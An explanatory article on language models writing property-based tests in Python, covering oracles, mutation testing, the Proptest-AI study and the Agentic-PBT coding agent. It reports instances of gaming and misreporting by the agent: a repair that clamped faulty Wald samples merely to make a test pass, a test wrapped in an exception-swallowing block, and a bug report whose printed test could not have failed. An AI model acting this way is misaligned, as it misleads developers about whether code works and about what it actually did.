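# Language models writing property-based tests, and the problem of a model writing its own oracle

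## Property-based tests and the oracle they depend on

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule, called a property, that a program must obey on every valid input, and a library checks the rule on many inputs that it generates. For example, one property of a sorting function is that its output is in ascending order. In the more familiar unit test, the programmer picks an input, works out the right answer, and checks that the program returns it, for instance that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test needs a general rule because the programmer doesn't know in advance which inputs the library will generate.

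Property-based testing goes back more than twenty years to QuickCheck, a library for the functional language Haskell. Python programmers who use the method mostly rely on Hypothesis, an open-source library, but it is still uncommon. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2027) cites a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers in which 4% mentioned Hypothesis and 53% mentioned pytest, the most common framework for unit tests. Language models now write property-based tests too, and researchers have been asking whether those tests are any good since at least *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023).

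### A test for quicksort

Quicksort is a standard algorithm for putting a list in order, and Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, use it to introduce the technique. In Hypothesis such a test takes a few lines:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(xs):
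    ys = quicksort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The last line is the oracle, the part that decides whether the program's output is acceptable. Here it is an assertion, a statement that stops the test with an error if its condition is false. It compares each element of the output with the next and fails if any pair is out of order. The line that starts with @given, called a decorator in Python, supplies the inputs. The expression inside it is the generator, which Hypothesis calls a strategy. It produces varied lists of integers, including the empty list, lists with negative numbers and lists with repeats. Hypothesis runs the function on 100 such lists unless the programmer sets another number. Programmers who set one often choose a lower number. In a sample of 367 tests that de Oliveira and colleagues took from open-source projects, the most common explicit setting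 was 10.

When a list makes the assertion fail, Hypothesis first shrinks it by trying smaller and simpler variants and keeping those that still fail. It then reports the simplest counterexample it found. De Oliveira and colleagues demonstrate this with an addition function they deliberately broke so that it subtracts whenever its first argument is above 10,000. They tested the property that add(x, y) equals add(y, x), and Hypothesis reported x = 10001 and y = 1. The bug doesn't occur when x is 10,000, and adding 0 gives the same result as subtracting it, so a programmer can identify the bug almost directly from the two reported values.

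The quicksort test above has a large hole in it, though. Consider this version of the function:

```python
def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

For the input [3, 1, 3, 2] it returns [1, 2, 3]. One of the threes has gone, because elements smaller than the pivot go to the left, larger ones go to the right, and further elements equal to it go nowhere. The output is still in order, so the test passes, on 100 lists or on a million. A function that returned an empty list every time would pass too. As Naziri and colleagues point out, catching dropped elements takes a second check, that the output is a permutation of the input: the same elements, each the same number of times. One more line does it, with Counter, a standard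 Python tool that counts how often each element occurs:

```python
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

Hypothesis will now quickly generate a list with a repeated element and shrink it, probably to [0, 0]. For integers, the two checks fully determine the correct output, because a list of integers has exactly one ordered permutation, but few programs can be completely specified so briefly.

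### What the test approximates, and how it goes wrong

Stated generally, a program f takes inputs from a set X, and its specification covers only the inputs that meet a precondition, pre. For a property P, the test is after this statement:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

This means that for every x in X, if x meets the precondition, then P holds of x and the output f(x). X is usually far too large to test in full, so the test checks a sample, and a pass is evidence rather than proof. If one in a hundred of the generator's inputs triggers a bug, 100 independent draws miss it with probability 0.99^100, about 37%. (Hypothesis also tries edge cases, so the actual probability differs.) But the first quicksort test missed the lost duplicate because P holds even when a duplicate is missing, so no amount of sampling would have helped.

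A test is valid if it runs without errors of its own. A test that calls a strategy Hypothesis doesn't have is invalid, whatever property it checks. A property is sound if it never rejects behaviour that the specification allows. If the quicksort test used < instead of <=, it would require each element to be strictly smaller than the next. That property is unsound because a correct quicksort fails it on [0, 0]. The failure is a false alarm, meaning a test failure that does not reveal a bug. A carelessly written generator can also cause false alarms. If it draws floating-point numbers, it will sooner or later produce NaN ("not a number"), for which every ordering comparison is false. The assertion then fails on a list that quicksort was never meant to order. This terminology is not standard. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls an oracle "complete"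 if it never rejects correct behaviour and "sound" if everything it accepts is correct.

A sound property, such as "the output is a list", may still be useless. To measure how much a test can detect, researchers use mutants, which are copies of the program with a deliberately inserted fault, typically one small change to a line. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. *Teralizer* (2025), a paper on turning unit tests into property-based ones, gives an example using the absolute-value function, which returns x unchanged if x ≥ 0 and flips its sign otherwise. The mutant replaces x ≥ 0 with x = 0. A unit test that checks abs(0) = 0 passes on both versions because zero meets both conditions. A test that runs on many inputs soon tries a positive number, gets a negative result and kills the mutant. Measuring tests with mutants assumes that real faults are small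 departures from correct programs and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones.

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, used mutants to compare property-based tests with unit tests. Canedo (2026) restates their main figures in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*. Per test, the property-based tests were roughly 50 times as effective. But across 40 Python projects, unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants detected, while property-based tests found 467, because the projects contain far more unit tests. The fiftyfold figure also counts a property-based test as one test even though it runs on many inputs. This matters less than one might expect, since 76% of the mutants these tests detected were detected within the first 20 inputs. Tests that checked for exceptions, membership in a collection or the right type were over 19 times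 more effective than other property-based tests, which may only be because many mutants break programs in crude ways.

The number of mutants a test catches measures only how well it detects changes to the current code, because every mutant is a modified copy of that code. If the current code is wrong, a test that treats the mistake as correct can still score very well.

### Kinds of oracle

The quicksort that loses duplicates is a handy probe for comparing oracles, since some kinds catch it and others don't.

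A contract oracle checks whether the result of one call meets a condition. Both quicksort assertions are contract oracles, but only the permutation check catches the fault.

A differential oracle compares the output with that of an independent implementation. The example on the Hypothesis home page runs a home-made sort and Python's built-in sorted() on the same list and requires equal results, which exposes the lost duplicate. Comparison with a trusted implementation was the most common category in de Oliveira and colleagues' sample, at about 30% of the tests, though they defined the category broadly. One of their examples computes the expected timestamp with a line of arithmetic, which is a contract under Naziri and colleagues' definitions. Differential oracles require an existing correct implementation, which new programs seldom have.

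A metamorphic oracle runs the program twice, changing the input in a planned way between runs, and checks that the two outputs are related as the change implies. For example, sorting a list and sorting its reverse must give the same output. Nobody needs to know the correct output for either list. But the faulty quicksort passes this test because it loses the same duplicates both times. Checking that adding one element to the input makes the output one element longer would catch the fault.

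A round-trip oracle checks that applying an operation and then its inverse returns the original input. For example, a test might encode a string, decode it, and compare the result with the original. About 14% of the sampled tests did this. The method doesn't work for quicksort, because sorting has no inverse, and it can miss bugs even where it does apply. If the encoder and decoder both return their argument unchanged, the test passes for every string.

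A no-crash oracle requires only that the program not crash, so the faulty quicksort passes this as well. Barr and colleagues class such checks as implicit oracles because a crash is an obvious fault in nearly any program, and nobody has to specify what the particular program should do. These checks therefore take little effort to write, but they miss every wrong answer that the program returns without crashing.

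### The oracle problem

Any test that checks more than whether the program crashes needs a source for what the program should do. The "test oracle problem", as Barr and colleagues call it, is the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden's work in 1978, and their survey collected 694 publications on the subject and related topics up to 2012. They note that researchers had by then spent nearly four decades automating the choice of inputs, but that none of those advances dealt with checking the outputs. Hypothesis likewise generates and shrinks inputs, but whoever writes the test has to supply the assertion.

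The person or model writing the property can learn the code's intended behavior from several sources. One is documentation. If the faulty quicksort is documented as returning all the elements of the list in ascending order, a property based on that description requires both threes, and the code fails it. The task description the programmer worked from can serve equally well. So can general knowledge, since anyone familiar with sorting functions expects them to keep repeats. But general knowledge is little help with house rules, such as the order total at which a shop grants a discount. Documentation helps only if its author described the intended behavior rather than the finished code, because a description of the finished code includes its faults.

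The code itself differs from the other sources of properties because a property that restates the code can't contradict it. Someone who reads the faulty quicksort will see that it keeps one copy of each element, and may well conclude that this is its purpose. They would then write the property that the output consists of the distinct elements in order, which passes on every list because it describes what the code already does.

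Canedo studied a stricter version of this dependence, in which the test calls the code under test to compute its expected value. In the air traffic simulator he tested, aircraft told to wait fly a racetrack-shaped pattern, and one test compared the pattern's width with twice the turn radius. The test got that radius from the simulator's own function, using the aircraft's actual speed. A mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots. Because the turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, the pattern shrank by 24%, well outside the test's 6% tolerance. The test still passed because the expected width shrank by the same amount. When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedure instead, the tests killed 8 more of the module's 46 mutants. The study covers one system and has one author, and the dependence explains only part of the tests' weakness. Of the 32 distinct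 mutants that the original tests missed, 15 were in functions the tests never called.

A property that someone writes down after reading the code is slightly better. Its expectation stays fixed when the code changes, so it can kill mutants and catch faults introduced later, but not faults that were already there when its author read the code.

### Right and wrong code, right and wrong properties

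Code and property can each be right or wrong. For the sorting function, whose users want duplicates kept, the four combinations come out like this:

| | Right property: every element of the input, in order | Wrong property: only the distinct elements, in order |
|---|---|---|
| **Right code:** keeps duplicates | Passes | Fails on [0, 0]: a false alarm |
| **Wrong code:** drops duplicates | Fails on [0, 0]: the bug comes to light | **Passes on every list: both are wrong and agree** |

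The test result doesn't distinguish between the two passing cells or between the two failing ones. Both failing cells give the counterexample [0, 0], so somebody has to decide whether the code or the property is wrong. If the code drops duplicates and the programmer wrongly changes the property to match, the case moves from the bottom left cell to the bottom right, and the test that had found the bug now passes with the bug still in the code.

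The frequency of the case in the bottom right cell depends on whether the two mistakes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the code is wrong one time in ten and so is the property. If the errors are independent, both are wrong one time in a hundred, and both are wrong in the same way even less often. If a single misreading of the task causes both errors, both can be wrong in the same way as often as one time in ten.

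This is why a self-written oracle is a concern. Such an oracle comes from the same language model that wrote the code it checks, or from the same coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands in a loop). Canedo's simulator is an example, because AI tools working under Canedo's direction wrote both the modules and the property suites. Canedo counts this among the threats to the study's findings. People who test their own work run the same risk. Canedo had earlier checked each oracle by hand against a chosen fault, but switched to mechanically generated mutants because the person who picks the fault also wrote the oracle and has the same blind spots.

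## Proptest-AI: are model-written properties valid and sound?

Vasudev Vikram, Caroline Lemieux and Rohan Padhye were the first to try to measure systematically how often a language model writes a correct property. In the first version of *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, from July 2023, they tried GPT-4 on a few functions from three Python libraries. In a 2024 revision they named the method Proptest-AI and extended the study to 40 functions from ten libraries and to three models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models have long been superseded, so the percentages are out of date. The grading method remains more relevant, because anyone who grades model-written tests without a list of known bugs faces the same difficulty.

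### From documentation to test

Proptest-AI gives the model the online documentation of one library function, without the source code. In one-prompt mode, the model lists properties and writes a test for them in a single answer. In two-prompt mode, the first prompt, which Naziri and colleagues reproduce, asks for at most five properties of the function's output in natural language and adds "Do not write any tests." A second prompt in the same conversation asks for a Hypothesis test suite that checks those properties. Proptest-AI does not run or repair the tests.

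The 40 functions, all deterministic, came from standard Python modules such as datetime, statistics and zlib, and from outside libraries such as numpy, pandas and networkx. Vikram and colleagues collected five answers for each combination of function, model and mode. Of the 1,200 answers, only 16 contained no usable Python.

Since the properties come from documentation, they can contradict the code. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, therefore class the study with methods that take the expected behaviour from outside the implementation. But the properties may be less independent of the code than this suggests. The libraries are popular, and Vikram and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen both the documentation and the source code in training.

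### Validity and soundness

To grade a test, Vikram and colleagues ran it 1,000 times against the real library. They counted it as valid if no run raised an error other than a failed assertion, and as sound if no run raised any error at all.

GPT-4 wrote a typical invalid test for timedelta, Python's type for lengths of time. Its generator drew whole numbers of days, hours and weeks with no upper limit. When the total is too large, Python raises an overflow error and the test crashes before reaching its assertion. The 2023 paper's showcase test, as printed, has the same kind of error, because it draws an ordinary Python list and then reads its ndim, a NumPy array attribute that lists lack.

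| Model | Prompts | Tests written | Valid | Valid and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | one | 212 | 45.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | two | 733 | 54.6% | 41.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | one | 215 | 24.7% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | two | 931 | 45.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | one | 220 | 17.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | two | 799 | 26.2% | 15.5% |

In the best configuration, GPT-4 with two prompts, 306 of 733 tests (41.74%) ran and passed. Of the other 427, 333 stopped with errors and 94 ran but failed an assertion. GPT-4 therefore lost more tests to broken code than to wrong properties, although some of the broken tests may also have contained wrong properties. Vikram and colleagues restate the 41.74% as one good test per 2.4 samples. The rate varied by library, and tests for networkx and pandas did noticeably worse than those for zlib.

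The advantage of two prompts comes partly from how tests are counted. A one-prompt answer usually puts all its properties into one test, so a single wrong assertion makes the whole test invalid. A two-prompt answer spreads them over several small tests, so one mistake affects only one test. Vikram and colleagues similarly suggest that a smaller test leaves less room for the model to make something up. Users still got more good tests with two prompts. From 200 answers in each mode, GPT-4 produced 54 good tests with one prompt and 306 with two.

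### Two properties that were wrong

The NumPy function cumsum computes running totals, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 3, 6]. One model-written test required the output to have the same shape as the input. That is correct for a simple list of numbers. But NumPy promises the same shape only if the input is one-dimensional or the caller names an axis to sum along. Otherwise cumsum flattens the input first. In NumPy's own example, an array with two rows and three columns, [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]], becomes a flat row of six totals, [1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21]. A correct cumsum therefore fails the test. The model had the condition in front of it, in the documentation, and left it out. (Which model is unclear: the 2023 version credits the test to GPT-4 and the revision credits it to Gemini.)

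A more common mistake with cumsum was requiring the last running total to equal the sum of the array. NumPy's documentation warns against this for floating-point numbers, because the two computations can round differently. In the ten tests GPT-4 wrote for cumsum in 2023, 68% of the properties were sound, and most of the unsound ones made this mistake.

The other property concerns find_cycle, a function in the networkx library that looks for a loop in a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and raises an exception if there is none. GPT-4 wrote a test that required the graph to have fewer edges than nodes whenever find_cycle raised this exception.

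An undirected graph, whose edges have no direction, must have fewer edges than nodes if it has no cycles. Start with n unconnected nodes. As long as no cycle forms, each new edge joins two separate pieces into one, and at least one piece must remain, so there can be at most n − 1 edges. This argument fails for directed graphs, because two routes between the same nodes needn't form a cycle. NetworkX's *find_cycle* page gives an example with edges from 0 to 1, from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2. The graph has no directed cycle, but it has three nodes and three edges, so the test fails on correct behaviour. This time the model added a rule that isn't in the documentation and left out the condition that the graph must be undirected.

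Running the test 1,000 times can expose the mistake only if the generator can produce directed graphs, as this one could. Most of the generators that GPT-4 wrote for find_cycle in the 2023 version built only undirected graphs. With one of those, the same false property would pass every run, and the test would count as sound.

Rare inputs cause similar problems. GPT-4 wrote a test for isocalendar, which converts a date to the ISO system of numbered weeks, and allowed the ISO year to be either the calendar year or the one after. But the first days of January can belong to the previous ISO year, as 1 January 2021 does. This happens for only about one date in 400. A run of 1,000 evenly drawn dates would include none of these roughly one time in ten, and a run of 100, the Hypothesis default, would include none about four times in five. Many of the unsound tests were likewise right on most inputs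 and wrong on a few.

### Property coverage

A valid and sound test can still miss faults. In 2023, Vikram and colleagues used ordinary mutants to measure how well the tests detected faults. For the revision, they devised property coverage, which uses faults that target a particular property.

They had GPT-4 extract five properties from each function's documentation, 200 in total, and write five faulty versions of the function for each property. A faulty version, or property mutant, calls the real function and then spoils its output. One of the mutants for cumsum reverses the result, in essence like this:

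```python
def cumsum_mutant(a):
    return np.cumsum(a)[::-1]
```

For [1, 2, 3], it returns [6, 3, 1]. Vikram and colleagues then reran each test already found valid and sound, with the mutant in place of the real function, to see whether an assertion failed. A property counts as covered if at least one of the model's five answers contains a test that kills at least one of that property's mutants.

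| Model | Prompts | Mutants run | Average share killed | Share of the 200 properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | one | 89 | 79.8% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | two | 480 | 51.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | one | 293 | 58.0% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | two | 258 | 59.7% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | one | 140 | 43.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | two | 244 | 62.7% | 12% |

GPT-4 with one prompt has the highest share of mutants killed and nearly the lowest coverage. The share killed is calculated only from tests that passed the earlier checks. Few one-prompt tests passed, but those that did probably contained several assertions each and so killed many mutants. Coverage counts all 200 properties, including those for which the model never produced a usable test, and the best configuration covered 41 of them.

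Property coverage also has weaknesses. The reversed cumsum is meant to violate the property that running totals never decrease, but that property is false, because the running totals of [1, −1] are 1 and 0. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in the metric that models make in the tests. Reversing the output is still a real fault, and a test can catch it by checking, on integer inputs, that the last total equals the sum of the input. The metric would then count the false property as covered even though no test checks it.

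The faults are also easy to trigger, because a property mutant is defined as violating its property on every input, though there are exceptions in practice, such as reversing a single number. Many real bugs appear only on unusual inputs, which the generator has to find. Property coverage therefore measures the assertions much more than the generator. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, uses deliberately chosen bugs instead of automatically generated mutants.

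### Grading a property by running the library

A more basic problem with the soundness measure is that it counts every failed assertion as an error in the property, never as a bug in the library. Vikram and colleagues reasoned that a model is more likely to write a bad property than a released library is to contain a bug, but they call this "a weak assumption."

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, describe bugs for which it fails. Their coding agent tested whether NumPy's generator for the Wald distribution, which has no negative values, ever returns a negative number. Sometimes it did, because of a loss of numerical precision, and NumPy's maintainers merged a fix. The agent also tested a function in an Amazon library that splits a dictionary into chunks, and required the chunks to add up to the original. The function kept returning the first chunk. Under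 Proptest-AI's rule, a test that exposed either bug would have counted as unsound. (Random functions like NumPy's Wald generator weren't among the 40, but the rule would treat them the same way.)

The chunk bug also undermines the 2023 version's argument that a property that fails on a large share of inputs is most likely unsound, because a badly broken function makes a correct property fail that often too. The 2023 evaluation included manual inspection of any property that failed in more than 10% of runs, but the revision's main measure has no such step.

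*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) calls an oracle "implementation-derived" if it treats the current code as the authority on correct behavior. Such an oracle misses existing bugs. Proptest-AI's properties come from documentation, so they don't have this defect, but the procedure that grades them does. If the library has a bug, a correct property can fail and count as unsound, while a wrong property that agrees with the bug passes and counts as sound. Library bugs also distort the other measures. If the library crashes on a legitimate input, the test counts as invalid. Only tests counted as sound are run on the mutants, so a test that had found a real bug would add nothing to property coverage.

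To check the measure, Vikram and colleagues had raters judge the properties against the documentation rather than the library's behaviour. The raters examined the first five assertions in each of half the valid tests, spread evenly over the libraries. They judged 173 of 219 assertions (79%) sound. The figures were 74% for Claude 3 Opus, 82% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 83% for GPT-4, though Gemini's is based on only 28 assertions. Two raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

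The automatic measure almost always agreed with the raters. Every test it marked as unsound was also unsound according to the raters, and it missed one unsound test because 1,000 runs never hit the necessary edge case. Vikram and colleagues report this as 100% precision and 97.14% recall, which implies that the measure caught 34 of the 35 tests the raters found unsound.

The measure was right in all 34 sampled cases where it attributed a failure to the property. This is good evidence that the assumption had little effect on the study's own numbers. But the sample is small, and even if 8% of such failures were real bugs, finding none in 34 would not be very surprising. The functions tested were also established ones in widely used libraries, which probably have few bugs left that a short test can expose. When Naziri and colleagues later ran Proptest-AI with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on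 ten programs including compilers and databases, they judged 4 of 30 sampled failures to be real faults. Bugs should be more common still in code that a model has only just written, and discarding every failing property would discard the tests that found them.

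## Agentic-PBT: a coding agent searches 100 Python packages for bugs

Maaz and colleagues built Agentic-PBT to find bugs in published Python packages. Vikram and colleagues counted every failed assertion as a mistake in the property, but Agentic-PBT treats a failure as a possible bug and has a coding agent investigate it before reporting it. The system is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user names a module, file or function, and the agent works on it alone for roughly 110 turns, until it writes a bug report or concludes that it has found nothing. Because the prompt is just a text file, it should also work with other coding agents.

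### From reading the code to reporting a bug

The prompt gives the agent six steps. The agent first works out whether its target is a module, a file or a function. It then reads the documentation, function signatures and source code. Next it proposes properties, and after that it turns them into Hypothesis tests. It then runs the tests and investigates the results. Finally, if it is convinced that a failure comes from a genuine bug, it writes a report with the test, the counterexample, a short script that reproduces the failure, an explanation of why the behaviour is wrong and, if the repair is easy, a patch.

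The prompt suggests looking for properties such as round trips, agreement between a fast implementation and a simple one, and metamorphic relations like sin(π − x) = sin(x). For a library with only one or two entry points, such as a parser, it allows a no-crash oracle. It also recommends properties that involve several functions at once, which Proptest-AI could hardly produce from the documentation of a single function. One weak example checks that a sorted list has the same set of elements as the original. The faulty quicksort from the first section would pass this test because a set ignores repeats.

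Most of the prompt's rules are meant to prevent false alarms. The main one is "Only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have". Such a claim can be in a docstring (the description a programmer writes inside a Python function), in a comment, or in the way other code uses the function. The agent must not make up properties that merely seem true, and it must stop if it finds nothing worth testing in its target.

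A correct property can still fail on inputs that the function doesn't have to handle, so the prompt also tells the agent to read the function's callers. Suppose every caller checks that a list is non-empty before passing it to a helper. A test that passes the helper an empty list would raise a false alarm, and the helper's own documentation may well not mention the requirement. Ideally, the generator would produce all the valid inputs and no others. Where that is too hard, the prompt recommends leaving out some valid inputs rather than including invalid ones, because "90% is good enough". The agent will miss some bugs this way, since the omitted inputs are likely to include the unusual ones.

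When a test fails, the agent goes through a triage rubric before it reports anything. It has to reproduce the failure in a standalone script. It then judges whether the input is realistic, whether the callers rule it out, whether there is real evidence for the property, and whether the failure would affect users. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it narrows the generator or reads more of the code.

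The agent also has to check passing tests, in case they test nothing. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which a test passed because the agent had wrapped the whole test in a try-catch block, which catches errors, including failed assertions. When the agent noticed this and removed the block, the test failed and exposed a bug.

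### 984 reports from 933 modules

Maaz and colleagues tried the agent on 100 packages. They picked 15 from Python's standard library and 15 well-known third-party packages, such as NumPy and pandas, then drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. They ran the agent on each package's main module and every submodule one level down, for a total of 933 modules. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since superseded, and wrote 984 bug reports covering 786 of the modules. The runs took 136.6 hours of agent time and cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

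The agent wrote bug reports on 84% of the modules, a high share for such widely used packages, and Maaz and colleagues couldn't check them all by hand. They had Opus 4.1 score every report with a rubric meant to weed out clear false alarms, then drew 50 at random from the top 80% by score. (Their later article describes the 50 as manually selected.) Two of the researchers independently judged whether each report described a valid bug and, if so, whether they would report it to the package's maintainers. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 56% of the reports valid (95% confidence interval 42–70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting (19–45%).

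Those intervals account for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the judgements, and the two raters often disagreed. Before the discussion their Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. If each accepted about half the reports, that would mean they agreed on about 65% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The raters in the Proptest-AI study reached 0.86, but they only had to compare assertions with documentation, which is easier than deciding whether odd behaviour in an unfamiliar library is a bug. The raters were also assessing their own system, and three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model.

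Leaving out the lowest-scored fifth probably raised the share of valid reports. If none in that fifth were valid, the share among all 984 would be about 45%.

Maaz and colleagues used what they learned from the 50 reports to write a second rubric, with a maximum score of 15. Opus 4.1 gave full marks to 21 reports. The researchers judged 18 of these valid, and 17 of the 18 worth reporting. With only 21 reports, the true rate of valid ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%, but the ranking does seem to help a developer who has time to read only a few. A developer who reads only the top-scoring reports would still miss most of the useful ones, since there are roughly 250 to 315 among the 984 if the 32% figure is right.

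At $5.56 per report and a validity rate of 56%, each valid bug costs $9.93. Maaz and colleagues call this an upper bound on the real-world cost, because developers who know their own code could direct the agent better. The bound is shaky, since the cost rises to about $12.40 at a validity rate of 45%, and if 32% of reports describe bugs worth reporting, each of those bugs costs about $17. These figures exclude the time people spend reading the reports.

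The paper also compares the agent favourably with Proptest-AI, citing the 41% of tests that ran and passed in Proptest-AI's best configuration. That figure isn't comparable with the agent's 56%, because Vikram and colleagues counted tests that pass on the library, while a valid bug report comes from a test that fails on it. The study also can't show how many bugs the agent missed, since nobody knows how many the 100 packages contain.

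### A negative number from the Wald distribution

The Wald distribution, or inverse Gaussian, describes quantities such as the time a randomly moving particle with a steady drift takes to cover a given distance. Its values are always positive. NumPy's wald function draws random samples from it, given a mean and a scale, and the documentation requires the mean to be above zero.

Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* is a transcript of the agent at work on this function. The agent read the signature and docstring and then searched NumPy's own test files for the word "wald". The tests it found expect an error when the mean or the scale is zero, which confirmed that both have to be positive. It then proposed several properties, among them that every sample is positive, that no sample is infinite or NaN, and that the output has the requested shape. The test for the first of these was equivalent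 to this shorter version:

```python
positive = st.floats(min_value=1e-10, max_value=1e6)

@settings(max_examples=1000)
@given(positive, positive, st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_wald_is_positive(mean, scale, size):
    assert (np.random.wald(mean, scale, size) > 0).all()
```

The test failed, and Hypothesis reported a mean of 265,150, a scale of 0.00390625 and a size of 1. The agent wrote a script that fixed the random seed and drew ten samples with the same mean and scale. Two of them were exactly zero. Both parameters were within the documented limits, so the agent reported a bug and rated its severity high.

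About a month earlier, the run that Maaz and colleagues print in their paper had found a negative sample, which is harder to dismiss as harmless rounding than a zero. The test in that run used means of 100 million and above and required only that samples not be negative. It failed with a mean of 100 million and a scale of about 1.1.

Maaz and colleagues traced the error to catastrophic cancellation, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a computer subtracts two rounded numbers that are nearly equal. The standard formula for drawing Wald samples shows how this can happen. For a mean μ and a scale λ, draw z from the standard normal distribution, set y = μz², and compute

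x = μ + (μ / 2λ) · (y − √(4λy + y²))

The method then returns either x or μ²/x, with probabilities that depend on x. If μ = 10⁸, λ = 1 and z = 1, then y is 10⁸ and the square root is about 10⁸ + 2 − 0.00000002. The difference in the brackets is −2 + 0.00000002. Multiplying it by μ/(2λ), which is 5 × 10⁷, gives −10⁸ + 1, and adding μ gives x = 1.

So the whole answer depends on the 0.00000002. But near 10⁸, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 0.000000015 apart, and if the square root is off by one such step, x changes by about 0.75. For larger values of z, the correct x is smaller and the rounding errors are bigger, so the computed x can easily be zero or negative.

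The agent's repair was much worse than its test. In the transcript, it suggested replacing any zero or negative sample with a tiny positive number, which would have made the test pass but left the samples inaccurate. Maaz and colleagues state that this fix is not correct. They rewrote the calculation in a more stable form, and NumPy's maintainers showed that this reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The maintainers merged the patch, which appears in the release notes for NumPy 2.3.4.

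According to the Hypothesis project, the property came from the model's background knowledge that the Wald distribution produces only positive values, rather than from the code. The agent arguably stretched its rules, because the rubric treats a mathematical property that "code never claimed" as a false alarm. But NumPy documents the function as drawing from a Wald distribution, whose samples are positive by definition. An oracle like this is about as independent of the code as possible, since an error in NumPy's arithmetic can't change the definition.

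### Other bugs, and two misreadings

The agent needed no special knowledge to find the bug in slice_dictionary, the Amazon function that splits a dictionary into chunks. The function restarted from the beginning of the dictionary for every chunk, so it kept returning the first one. Hypothesis reduced the failure to a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of 1, for which the function returned the first entry twice. The library's maintainers merged a patch.

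Another case shows that an unsound property can find a real bug. The function item_hash, in a tool for Amazon's cloud services, computes a short code, or hash, from a piece of data. Before hashing a list, it hashes the elements and sorts the results. But the code used the return value of Python's sort method, which rearranges a list in place and returns None, so every list got the hash of None. The agent's test exposed the bug by requiring any two different lists to have different hashes. Maaz and colleagues submitted a patch. The property is unsound because a function that sorts correctly gives [1, 2] and [2, 1] the same hash. The agent's suggested repair keeps the sorting, so its test would fail on the repaired function if Hypothesis generated such a pair.

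The agent's report on easter(), a function in the python-dateutil package, was entirely wrong. The function computes the date of Easter by the Julian, Orthodox or Western method, and the agent required all three to return a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the Julian method returned 19 April, which is a Friday in Python's calendar, and the Orthodox method returned 5 May.

The documentation explains both results. According to dateutil's *easter* page, the Julian method calculates the date in the Julian calendar, and the Orthodox method converts that date to the Gregorian calendar. The calendars will be 16 days apart in 2480, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian, which is a Sunday. Python gives the weekday of 19 April as Friday because its date type treats every date as Gregorian. The limit to March and April was also wrong, since Orthodox Easter can fall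 in May, as it did in 2024.

Maaz and colleagues initially believed this report and selected it as one of the five to send to maintainers. Python-dateutil's maintainers replied that they intended the behaviour but acknowledged that it was confusing. The test printed in the agent's report could never have failed, because it sits inside a block that catches and ignores every exception. This is the same flaw the agent noticed and removed in the run with the try-catch block. The prompt asks for the exact test that failed, but the agent must have either altered the test for the report or found the dates in some other way.

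The frequency of the failures wouldn't have shown whether the code or the property was wrong. From 1900 to 2099 the Julian and Gregorian calendars are 13 days apart, which is not a whole number of weeks. The Julian method therefore never returns a date that Python counts as a Sunday, and the agent's property fails for every one of those years. The slice_dictionary property also fails whenever the dictionary needs more than one chunk, but in that case the code was wrong.

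Even careful reading might not have prevented the agent's mistake about LookupDict, a class in the popular requests library that holds the status codes web servers return. The class is a subclass of dict, Python's dictionary type, and has "Dict" in its name, so the agent tested whether it behaves like a dictionary. The GitHub user michal-klimek had already shown that it doesn't, since its list of keys comes back empty and 700 can't be read back after being stored under a new key. An earlier reply in the same discussion had insisted that LookupDict includes all the dictionary methods. But Maaz and colleagues recount that when someone raised the issue in 2022, a maintainer answered that the class was not meant to work like a dict. The agent had followed its instructions and found evidence for the property in the code, but only the maintainers could say that this evidence was misleading.

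### Who decides whether the code or the property is wrong

In Agentic-PBT, the agent decides whether the code or the property is at fault when a test fails. A reviewer or maintainer can reject a mistaken bug report, like the one on easter(), but if the agent wrongly decides that the property is at fault, it changes the test until it passes and the bug goes unreported. Maaz and colleagues reviewed only the reports, so they have no estimate of how many real bugs the agent dismissed.

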